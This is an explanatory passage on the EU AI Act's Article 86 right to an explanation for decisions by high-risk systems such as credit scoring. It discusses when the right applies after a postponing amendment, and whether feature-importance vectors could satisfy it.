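The EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope notes that high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness.

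It isn't clear whether the applicant can rely on Article 86 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and its text is unchanged, which suggests that the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for a fully automated refusal the GDPR may take precedence.

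An importance vector could supply some of the "main elements of the decision", such as an applicant's debts and income. It can't describe the system's role, because it doesn't show whether an employee reviewed the score or could have overruled it. BEUC, a campaign group, interprets the right more broadly and wants official guidelines under which the explanation must also let people recognise breaches of the act, such as missing human oversight or poorly validated data. A vector would fall far short of that requirement.

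Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single predictions could satisfy Article 86 without more information. But Article 86 requires an explanation of one decision, not the whole model, so an importance vector with a stated baseline may come closer to meeting the requirement than they suggest. Their doubt is stronger if the explanation has to help an applicant contest a refusal, because she would then need to know whether the stated reasons hold for cases slightly different from hers. A provider with an interest in the outcome can also influence which explanation she sees, so she needs some way to have the reasons checked against the model.
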